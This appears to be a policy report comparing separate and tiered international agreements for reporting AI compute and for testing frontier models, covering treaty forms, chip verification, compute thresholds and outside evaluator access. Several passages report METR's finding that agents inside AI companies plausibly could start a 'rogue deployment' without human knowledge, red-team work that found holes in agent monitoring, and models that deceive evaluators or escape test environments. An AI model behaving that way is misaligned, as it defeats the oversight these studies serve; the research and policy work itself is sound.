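# Separate or tiered international agreements for AI compute reporting and frontier AI safety

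## What would it mean to separate compute reporting from frontier safety?

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) could require states to report the computing power they host, to open the most advanced AI models to outside testing, or to do both. These duties would fall on different parties. Reports about computing power have to come from the owners of chips and data centres, which are spread across many countries. Testing an advanced model requires the cooperation of the company that built it, and the most powerful models come from the United States and China, according to The Straits Times' report *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). Separating the duties means writing them into different texts, so that a state can accept one without the other. Washington and Beijing have so far taken the smaller step of agreeing to further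 talks and a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* (2026).

### Compute, frontier models and access to them

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. In training, the developer repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the weights. The finished model also uses compute each time it answers a user. The size of a training run is measured by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations. The chips that perform them sit in data centres, which are buildings full of networked servers. Developers can rent these chips over the internet, so a company in one country may train its model in another.

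Governments might want to exchange figures on compute because chips, unlike ideas, are physical objects, and very few firms can make the best ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Public information still leaves large gaps, and the paper cites figures showing that the research group Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. A government that knew where the rest were would have a better idea of which countries could train an advanced model. It would also have a starting point for stricter rules. In the scheme Koopmanschap and Barten propose, states declare most of their existing capacity when they join, and detection is used to find whatever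 remains hidden.

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, but precise definitions differ. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use the term for "particularly capable" general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts general-purpose models and systems whose performance is at most a year behind the best. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also includes specialised models and sets no fixed threshold for training compute.

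A treaty would have to pick one of these definitions, and the choice would determine who has which obligations. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A one-year window would cover the leading developers of both countries, while a six-month window might cover only American developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* also acknowledges that a model trained on particular kinds of data may be dangerous in one field but score poorly on general tests, so a rule based on general capability could miss it. Thresholds based on chips or FLOP are easier to write into a treaty, but they can become outdated because the compute needed for a given dangerous capability may fall over time.

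An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and how it behaves. How much it can reveal depends on model access, the permission an outside evaluator has to use or examine the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, evaluators send queries and read the outputs, much as a customer would. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal states and the ability to fine-tune it, or train it further on data the evaluators choose. White-box access lets evaluators examine the internals fully. The timing of access also matters. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* (2026), the analyst Poe Zhao describes a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, to place an independent evaluator inside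 the laboratory with employee-level access while a model is still in development. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, Zhao adds, but current Chinese rules give no outside evaluator such a continuing role.

Governments have reason to want an agreement on testing because the risks cross borders. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In July 2026 a swarm of some 700 agents (AI systems that act with little human oversight) running on models from the American company OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Governments abroad would like to know how well such systems behave before they reach their networks, but often have little information beyond the developer's account. Competition is another reason for an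 agreement. A country that makes its developers wait for evaluators while rival developers release freely bears that burden alone, and a common duty would spread it.

### Reporting, limiting and testing are three duties

Reporting compute, limiting compute and testing models are three different duties, though public debate often conflates them. Suppose a company carries out a very large training run. Under a duty to report, its government tells the other parties where the run took place and how large it was, but the run's size breaks no rule. Under a limit, a run above the agreed number of FLOP is a violation even if the model turns out to be harmless. Under a duty to test, the developer must let evaluators examine the model, and the run's size may matter only as a sign that the model deserves attention.

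The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses thresholds measured in FLOP for quite different rules. It sets a "Monitored Threshold", above which an international authority watches training runs, and a "Strict Post-training Threshold", above which further training of existing models is illegal. Monitoring by an authority already goes beyond reporting, since a report can consist of a state's own figures. The methods of checking compliance also differ. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) has separate chapters on locating compute, checking that known compute is not running a large training run, and checking that the results of model evaluations are authentic.

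None of these duties can replace the others. Even with a complete register of chips, governments would not know what the models running on them can do. A limit on training compute would not settle that question either. Finke expects AI to keep improving under such a limit, even one below the amount developers commonly use, because training data and algorithms would keep getting better. And a perfect evaluation of one company's model would not reveal a data centre that its owner has kept secret.

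In this report, a baseline agreement is one that mainly requires reporting, whether on AI chips, data centres or large training runs. A frontier safety agreement requires the developers of frontier models to accept evaluation, outside access, security rules or limits. Limits are measured in compute, but they belong in the second group because they restrict what developers may do.

### The legal forms

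A treaty is a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. It may consist of a single text or several related ones. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* notes that states use "treaty", "convention", "agreement" and "protocol" without any precise system, so the title matters little. A state usually joins in two steps. It first signs the treaty, which announces that it intends to become a party and obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. It then ratifies the treaty, giving what the Council of Europe's glossary of treaty terms calls "definitive consent". The interval gives the government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. A state that took no part in the negotiations can usually join later by accession, which has the same effect as ratification.

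| Form | Whom it binds | Does it need its own ratification? |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The states that ratify it or accede to it | Usually |
| Framework convention | Its parties, mostly to aims, institutions and general duties | Usually |
| Protocol | The states that accept the protocol, often fewer than the parties to the main treaty | Usually |
| Annex | As a rule, every party to the treaty it belongs to | No |
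| Political declaration | Nobody in law; its force is political or moral | No |

*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a chapter on treaty design for AI, describes a framework convention as a treaty in which states first accept loosely specified obligations and later make them specific through protocols. The usual example comes from environmental law, where the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer set general objectives and the 1987 Montreal Protocol added substantive obligations. For AI, the chapter favors a hybrid convention that has a wide scope and already contains specific obligations wherever states agree on them.

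Anyone who proposes "a protocol on frontier safety" has to say which kind, because there are several and they bind states in different ways. An optional protocol usually dates from the same day as its parent treaty, but states must ratify it separately, and it lets some parties go further than the rest. A protocol of signature covers minor matters, such as how to interpret a clause, and a state normally accepts it automatically by ratifying the main treaty.

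An annex is part of the treaty it is attached to. Drafters use annexes for technical details. The superintelligence draft, for example, leaves the precise definition of an AI chip to an annex. Many treaties let the parties update an annex through a quicker procedure than the main text requires.

A political declaration is the least demanding form of agreement for a state. Declarations generally set out principles, and states do not sign and ratify them, according to the Department of Justice Canada. There are exceptions, such as the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong, which is a treaty because the United Kingdom and China intended it to be binding.

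### One treaty, one treaty with tiers, or separate instruments

The ways of combining the duties are easiest to compare from the position of a state that has AI chips but no company that has ever trained a frontier model. Hostland, a hypothetical example, has a 100-megawatt data centre. That is about 100,000 H100-equivalents by Koopmanschap and Barten's rough conversion, where one H100-equivalent is the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. A foreign cloud company owns the building, and developers from several countries rent the chips.

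**Under one treaty with the same duties for all,** Hostland ratifies once and accepts everything. It must declare to the other parties its chips, its data centre and any large training run there. It must also meet the treaty's frontier safety requirements, which might include passing a law that obliges developers to admit evaluators and setting up an authority to enforce it. Hostland has no frontier developer of its own, so it would have little use for most of these safety requirements. It would still need the security rules, because if a foreign developer trains a frontier model in its data centre, the weights are on Hostland's territory and somebody there has to guard them. The negotiators would also have to settle whether the duty to admit evaluators falls on the state where the developer has its headquarters or the state where the chips run.

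If Hostland disliked the testing articles, it could try to enter a reservation, a statement by which a state excludes certain provisions for itself. But a treaty may forbid reservations, and any reservation must be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Where testing is half of that purpose, a reservation against it would probably fail. Hostland would then have to accept both duties or stay out, and if it stayed out, the other parties would lose its compute report too. Hesitation over testing among the states with frontier developers could also delay reporting for everyone. Treaties between many states commonly enter into force only after a fixed number of ratifications, and some also require that certain states be among them.

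**One treaty with tiers.** Hostland again ratifies once, and every party reports its compute, but the testing articles now require evaluations only from parties that meet a condition, such as having a frontier developer. Hostland only has to report unless it meets that condition. If it does, the heavier duties begin that day without another vote in its parliament, because Hostland accepted them when it ratified the treaty.

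Hostland's tier then depends on how the drafters word the condition. If it refers to the developer's headquarters, Hostland stays in the lower tier even while a developer based elsewhere trains a frontier model in its data centre. If it refers to the place of training, a single large rental contract could move Hostland into the upper tier. A cautious government might also dislike agreeing in advance to duties that depend on a frontier nobody can define today.

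With separate instruments, Hostland ratifies the baseline agreement and submits its reports, but does not join the frontier safety agreement. It has no testing obligations, whatever its customers train, until it ratifies that second agreement. The states with frontier developers can begin testing without waiting for Hostland, or could start with a political declaration that needs no ratification. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) broadly follows this pattern, with an international agency to run frontier evaluations and a separate agreement on chips. However, a model trained in Hostland may face no test under either agreement if the developer's home state has also stayed out of the frontier safety agreement.

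If a framework convention's protocol on testing needs its own ratification, the convention and protocol work like separate instruments for Hostland. The arrangement can still look like a tiered treaty, and the United Nations guide uses the term "two-tier system" when some parties accept an optional protocol and others do not. Hostland consents to a tiered treaty only once, and a change in the facts can then trigger the duty to test, whereas under a separate protocol or treaty that duty begins only after Hostland consents a second time.

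A cap on training compute would affect Hostland more directly than testing would. Hostland has no model to submit to evaluators, but its data centre could house a run that exceeds the cap, so it would need to know what its customers were doing and be able to stop them. Finke therefore expects the signatories of an agreement on limits to press other states to sign, and thinks it likely that every state able to house frontier development would eventually join. Negotiators who wanted limits and tests in the same upper tier could not make having a frontier developer the only condition for entry, because Hostland would then escape the limit.

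## What would compute reports show, and how could they be checked?

The simplest report Hostland could file is a count of the AI chips on its territory, in H100-equivalents. The parties would have to agree how many H100s each newer chip counts as. Other governments could use the total to work out the most AI computing Hostland could host in a year, but not what its customers do with the chips.

A list of data centres above a certain size would also show where the chips are and who owns them. Location matters because a large training run usually needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so 100,000 chips in one building are more useful for it than the same number spread over a hundred universities.

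Owners may resist publishing such a list. In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT is auditing the energy and water use of more than 400 data-centre projects, and 95% of them replied to its questions. But when ERCOT asked for permission to publish the individual answers, along with noise levels and GPS coordinates, only six projects had agreed by 3 December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). An ERCOT official attributed this partly to worries about revealing exact locations, and the operator now asks only for the county. An AI agreement might get fuller answers if only the other parties received exact locations and the public saw national totals. But the Texan projects were answering an authority in their own state, and governments may be much more reluctant to tell a rival where their largest computers are. The UN Scientific Advisory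 Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes this as a trade-off between transparency and security, since a location or capacity figure can reveal other strategic information.

Reports on training runs would give the size, dates, location and developer of each run above an agreed number of FLOP. In one version, which the UN board considers technically feasible, the developer would notify its host government or an international body in advance, and the company renting out the chips would confirm the notification before granting access. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes a proposed US-Chinese deal, Plan A, under which data centres that train AI would enter the size of their runs in a public database.

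The most detailed report would divide compute by purpose, separating, for example, research and training from serving customers. Only the companies that run the workloads have this information, so a government would be passing on their figures.

The parties would also have to decide whether to count compute under the country where it is located or the country that uses it. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips rented from abroad provide about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of the compute it could use to train the most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100s. A register organised by location would credit all of these chips to other countries. Reports could name both the host and the user, as long as nobody counts the same chips twice.

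### From chips to operations

The size of a training run follows from four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves in practice. It stays well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Take 10,000 H100s, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

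10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Hostland's data centre has ten times as many chips and could do ten times as much in the same period.

An error in any one factor changes the compute estimate by the same proportion. If another government knew how many chips the run used and for how long, but knew only that utilisation was between 30% and 50%, its estimate would range from 2.3 to 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An agreement would also need to specify the number format used for peak speed, because an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

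Governments can also use the formula to check one report against another. At full utilisation, 10,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. A country that declared 10,000 of them and then reported a run larger than that would have to explain the difference.

### Checks from outside the data centre to inside the chip

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by maturity. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have production systems or functional prototypes. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering work but no fundamental research. Mechanisms that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari calls the rest "speculative". The table gives his ratings for the mechanisms most relevant to compute reports, ordered roughly from least to most intrusive.

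| Check | What it could help confirm | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Trade data | Flows of chips between countries | Currently deployable |
| Chip registry | Who holds each chip | Near-term |
| Power monitoring | Rough size of a data centre | Currently deployable; near-term for recognising AI work |
| Cloud billing records | Chip-hours used by each customer | Currently deployable |
| Customer identity checks | Who is renting the chips | Near-term |
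| Workload classification | Whether a job is AI training | Currently deployable with cooperative providers; otherwise near-term |
| Physical inspection | Chips and equipment on site | Currently deployable |
| Location check by the chip | Where a chip is | Near-term in software; stronger hardware versions require R&D |
| Operation counter on the chip | FLOP performed | Requires R&D |
| Cryptographic proof of training | How a developer trained a particular model | Requires R&D |

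**Supply-chain records** track chips without anyone visiting a data centre. Each chip receives an identifier at the factory, and a registry records its sale, installation and destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for fissile material. Ansari thinks this is practical because there are few factories; fewer than two dozen plants made chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. A US rule of November 2026 will soon create some of these records. It requires exporters to get a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but ChinaTalk notes that shipments to buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports them monthly. A registry shows where a chip went, but not whether anyone has switched it on.

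Power and satellite data can show that a declared data centre exists and roughly how large it is. Harvard researchers found 403 large American data centres using a database of such sites, satellite images and OpenStreetMap, according to ServerNews (*Американские ЦОД гиперскейл-уровня уже потребляют электроэнергию как целые штаты*, in Russian). They had no meter readings, so they used each site's capacity and likely load to estimate that the sites consumed 68 to 99 terawatt-hours over a year. They could not say how much of that went to AI. Ansari adds that no published study measures how often power-based detection mistakes other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, for AI training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines a finer measurement, whether the current feeding a chip matches the work its operator has declared, but this would require equipment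 inside the building.

Cloud companies already record which chips a customer used and for how many hours, for billing. They can also use software to guess what the customer was doing. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. Even at that accuracy, most flagged jobs could be false alarms if large training runs are rare. Suppose that 10 jobs out of 1,000 are such runs and that the classifier errs 5% of the time on every kind of job. It would flag about 59 jobs, about 50 of them wrongly. That could be acceptable if a regulator had a way to look more closely at the 59. A more basic gap is that cloud records leave out chips that a company owns and uses itself.

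**Inspectors** can count the chips in a building and compare the result with the registry. Ansari's sources identify no technical obstacle to such visits, but the visits require many staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors prioritize the jobs using the most compute. To find out what those jobs were for, inspectors would need to see records and perhaps code that companies guard closely.

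Several designs are meant to verify the work without exposing it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes tapping the data centre's network and sending the evidence to a separate auditing environment. Repeated computations and cross-checks protect the result, and the environment releases only a disclosure in a format agreed beforehand. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) outlines a related scheme that combines special monitoring hardware with a data centre that both sides have verified. According to that paper, verification of data-centre AI is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

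Mechanisms on the chip are the most intrusive because they are permanent for the owner. The easiest to build is a location check. Servers at known places send the chip a cryptographic challenge and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply limits how far away the chip can be. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up and running such a system would cost under $1 million over several years.

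Counting operations on the chip is much harder. The H100 has performance counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure mechanism would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to carry it. An agreement that depended on that mechanism would have to wait about five and a half to eight years. The experts the UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted disagreed even more widely about hardware verification between states. The optimists estimated that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the pessimists thought it impossible.

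How secure the hardware must be depends partly on who might attack it. A company trying to avoid reporting has fewer means than a state that can take chips apart in its own laboratories. Ansari argues that verification could work even if chips can be broken into, as long as an attack leaves evidence that inspectors can find later. He attributes this standard to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

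Cryptography may eventually offer proof without special chips, but it still requires far more computing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes software that can prove which model produced a given reply, using about 72 times the ordinary amount of computing per GPU (the most common type of chip for AI). The proof covers a single reply, not a training run.

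### Dean and Larsen's workload logs

Governments can check reports about chips and data centres with existing tools. They would depend on companies' own records to check how compute is divided among kinds of work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a way to keep such records and publish the results. Dean and Larsen want companies to slow AI development by moving compute away from research that makes models more capable, but a treaty could adopt the disclosures they propose without the slowdown.

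The company would log every workload on its chips. Each entry includes the GPU-hours used, the type of chip, and details such as who ran the job and, for research, the code and datasets. People and AI classifiers then sort the entries into work that improves capabilities and work that does not, and the company converts hours on different chips into one unit. Perhaps every two weeks, it publishes the share of compute in each category, an estimate of the error rate, and any discrepancies that an outside auditor could not resolve when verifying the shares. The company also describes perhaps 30 projects that it classed as non-capabilities work, which it draws at random in proportion to their compute, so that readers can judge the sorting themselves.

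In the paper's example, capabilities research takes 64% of a company's compute and serving customers takes 19%. Another 7% is idle, while other research and safeguards against misuse take 4% each. The remaining 2% serves customers but also feeds back into training, and including it brings the capabilities total to 66%.

Sorting the work requires judgement. Dean and Larsen count anything that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, and they admit there are many edge cases. Two governments could apply different rules to identical logs and publish different shares. Ambiguous wording already makes other AI disclosures hard to check. *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims from 12 model creators and found that only 21% could be directly verified from the information released with them. Ambiguous wording was among the main reasons.

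Dean and Larsen estimate that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6%, even if companies were under strong pressure to misreport. The estimate does not come from a trial. They consider their basic method, without those measures, not robust enough to verify a slowdown. In the version on their blog, they write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

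If an error of 6% means six percentage points of a company's compute, auditors could easily distinguish the 66% in the example from the 20% that the authors show for a company that has slowed down. But they could not be sure that a company reporting 14% had stayed below a cap of 15%, the level Larsen and Dean use when estimating the effect of a slowdown.

Interpreting the reported shares of compute also requires a reliable total. If a company doubles its chips and cuts capabilities research from 64% to 40% of its compute, the compute used for that research still rises by a quarter. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore asks auditors to confirm both that the compute they can see is divided as claimed and that the company has no other compute. A national register of chips would help with the second check, so even this company-level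 scheme would benefit from a baseline agreement.

### Compute thresholds already in law

Some governments already impose duties based on how much compute a training run uses. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that more capable models are likely to have dangerous capabilities that nobody has observed in existing ones. A developer can estimate the compute before the run starts, so a law can flag a model for attention before anyone can test it.

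| Rule | Threshold | Status | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach it at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Duties have applied since August 2025 | 29 days |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | In effect since January 2026 | 289 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 289 days |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP for most models | Revoked in January 2025 | 289 days |
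| US rule on rented chips | About 760 H100s | In effect since 19 November 2026 | Not applicable |

European law presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses systemic risk, so its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The Californian and New York laws also require published safety frameworks and incident reports. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026, would turn this approach into national law and permanently override the states' own versions.

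The reporting required by Executive Order 14110 came closest to what a baseline agreement would need. It covered large training runs and computing clusters with fast enough networking and a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s, so Hostland's data centre would have been right at the threshold. The order is rather thin evidence that governments can administer such reporting, though Ansari takes it as proof. It lasted less than 15 months and, as he acknowledges, nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if developers wanted to evade the requirements.

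The US rule on rented chips counts hardware instead of operations. It requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would need just over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold, so the rule covers even clusters too small to reach it quickly. ChinaTalk doubts whether the US Commerce Department will enforce the rule.

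None of these rules requires one state to report its compute to another. The European law and the former US order relied on companies' own figures, and Ansari found no independent technical way to verify them.

### What the figures leave out

A compute report describes how much computation was used to train a model. The run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP calculated above might produce an excellent model or a failed experiment, depending on the data and algorithms, and the report would look the same either way. Only an evaluation would show how good the model is and whether its safeguards work.

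The compute reported for a training run can also become a poor guide to what the model can do after the run ends. Fine-tuning can change what a model does, yet it typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to a study that Ansari cites. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by using more compute on each question. The *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that rapid growth in this use of compute could undermine rules that rely on training compute thresholds.

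Better algorithms cause a slower but larger problem by reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* argues that falling training costs let more developers reach a given level of performance and let those with the most compute reach a higher one. A report on the largest runs would therefore still identify the developers most likely to produce new capabilities, but it would miss a growing number who can reproduce older ones.

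The speed of this change is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That range is equivalent to a 1.8- to 5.3-fold reduction each year. The estimate is based on how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, so it may not hold for current models or for dangerous capabilities.

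If the rate held, a developer could match the performance of the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP run two years later with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even at the slowest rate in the range, the new run would need about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the European threshold. Meanwhile, the compute used for frontier training has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari, so the largest runs grow tenfold in 20 months. A fixed threshold would therefore cover more and more of the leading developers' models but miss new models as capable as the ones it first covered. The European Commission can change its threshold, but the AI Act has no formula for adjusting it automatically.

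## What would model access and evaluation require in addition?

Compute reports can help governments decide whose models to examine, but developers have more to lose from an evaluation than from a compute report. An evaluation can expose how a model works, how the company trained it and where its safeguards fail.

### Five levels of access

At the lowest level, black-box access, evaluators can only query the model. If it writes working attack code, they know it has that ability, but a refusal does not show that it lacks the ability. The developer reveals little except how capable an unreleased model is. Evaluators also have reason to keep their questions secret, because questions about pathogens may be dangerous to circulate, and a developer who sees the questions could train the next model to pass. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that outside access often stops at this level and depends on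 the developer's discretion.

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. At the next level of access, they give evaluators a "helpful-only" version without these safeguards, which mostly complies. Evaluators can then measure what the model could do if users got around the safeguards, which sometimes happens. They can also compare the two versions to see how much protection the safeguards add. The developer risks someone stealing the login to a model that will help with almost anything.

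Access to internal records, such as training details, source code, logs and internal documents, lets evaluators check claims about the company as well as the model. When the nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risks, the company supplied existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, according to METR (2025). According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), a later Anthropic report on the risk that AI will automate AI research drew on internal test suites, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how the company used its own models. An outsider could not have reconstructed that evidence by querying the model.

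These records expose training methods and business plans. Anthropic considers information about its compute and training commercially sensitive, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). A baseline agreement would be less intrusive, but it would also collect compute figures, so it too would need confidentiality rules.

Evaluators with access to a model's weights can study its internal calculations and may find signs that it recognises a test even when its answers don't show this. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board considers the available techniques inadequate for reliably verifying a model's inner workings to other parties. The developer would therefore risk its most valuable secret, the weights, without knowing how much evaluators would learn. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's permission, so evaluators might have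 to work on the developer's own machines.

An evaluator placed inside the company during training can see how the model is developed, compare the company's stated safety procedures with what its staff do, and raise problems before the model is finished. This requires the company to share much of what it would tell an employee.

### Amodei's embedded evaluators

Dario Amodei proposed this last arrangement in an essay on 12 September 2026. He wanted every frontier company to grant evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). The evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents. They would also help assess alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended) in both training processes and finished models.

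The evaluators were the first of three steps. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei expected voluntary standards to work better with evaluators to verify compliance, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Companies that slow down would want evidence that their competitors had too, much as states do under an arms control treaty.

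Anthropic committed to the first step voluntarily. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share it when the stakes justify it.

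That exception matters for treaty drafting. White-box access, as *Frontier AI Auditing* defines it, includes the model's architecture. An evaluator working inside the company can therefore know more about the company's conduct than someone with white-box access, but less about the model's design. A treaty that required only "the highest level of access" would leave the parties to argue about what they had promised. Its drafters would do better to list the information that evaluators may see.

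METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say publicly if it considers a redaction unjustified. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. An intermediate tier gives evaluators more information and lets them publish without approval.

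These terms were hard to agree on. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. An evaluator may need those same secrets to judge a risk.

Anthropic compares the scheme with banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners have more authority, because a bank cannot switch regulators if it dislikes their findings, whereas Anthropic chose METR and offered the access voluntarily. Anthropic lists four conditions for a good evaluator: independence, expertise, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. An international agreement would also have to address evaluators' nationality, since an evaluator can be independent of a company but answer to a government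 that wants the company's secrets.

Each evaluator is also another target for thieves. METR takes advice on security from outside experts and tests its defences at least once a year, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Attackers nevertheless stole a key that gave access to public models in 2026 and later probed METR's systems, according to METR's *Updates*. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. The team embedded at Anthropic keeps its work from METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects.

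### Testing by governments and by METR

Some governments have their own evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was one of two outside organisations that examined the alignment of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models. The National Security Agency (NSA), a signals intelligence agency, has a central role in the framework, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

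A draft of the order proposed 90 days for these reviews, but the final text allowed 30 after industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government was not publishing the rules for its reviews. Without those rules, a foreign government would have trouble working out what an American approval meant.

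In 2026, METR ran a broader pilot evaluation of the risk of losing control of AI at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. METR obtained technical access to each company's models and reviewed non-public information about their capabilities, alignment and control measures. According to Neal & Leroy (2026), the firm that advised METR on the agreements, METR wrote a private report for each company. It then published a joint Frontier Risk Report.

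The models METR evaluated included the most capable ones that the companies were using internally. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge. METR did not conclude that any agents had done this. A treaty might still need to cover models before their release, because a test of only the products on sale could have missed the systems that concerned METR.

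Two smaller exercises give an idea of the work involved. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. In the other, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, with only three and six person-weeks of work respectively. But each took most of the 30 days that the American order allows for a review, and each covered only monitoring.

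### Binding and voluntary duties

Few existing rules combine legal force with deep access for outside evaluators.

| Arrangement | What developers do | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures for Generative AI Services | Let regulators inspect training data and algorithms | Binding on providers of public services |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Validate safety during training | Guidance |
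| US executive order of June 2026 | Give the government early access to models | Voluntary |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Use internal checks and an outside auditor | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety frameworks and report incidents | Binding, chiefly on large developers; New York's from 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic's arrangement with METR | Give evaluators employee-level access | Voluntary commitment |

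China's rules depend on whether a company provides a generative AI service to the public on the mainland, Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. A company that does may have to file information with the authorities and undergo a security assessment before launch. The Interim Measures also regulate how the company handles and labels training data. After launch, it has further duties on content, user protection and labelling AI-generated material.

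Chinese regulators therefore have the legal right to inspect a provider that has not invited them, which METR lacks. METR's team, however, can be present throughout development. The Chinese rules could also miss some models. Zhao points out that releasing weights for download may not clearly count as providing a service. By the same reasoning, the duties might not apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research, and METR's findings concerned agents deployed inside companies.

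The two approaches are more alike in their concerns than in their legal form. China's Framework 3.0 names models that deceive evaluators, escape test environments or improve themselves, but it is only guidance from a standards committee. Beijing may also distrust Amodei's version because his essay combines it with measures to preserve the American lead, including a block on chip sales to China. Zhao expects Beijing to weigh both the safety benefits and the competitive effects.

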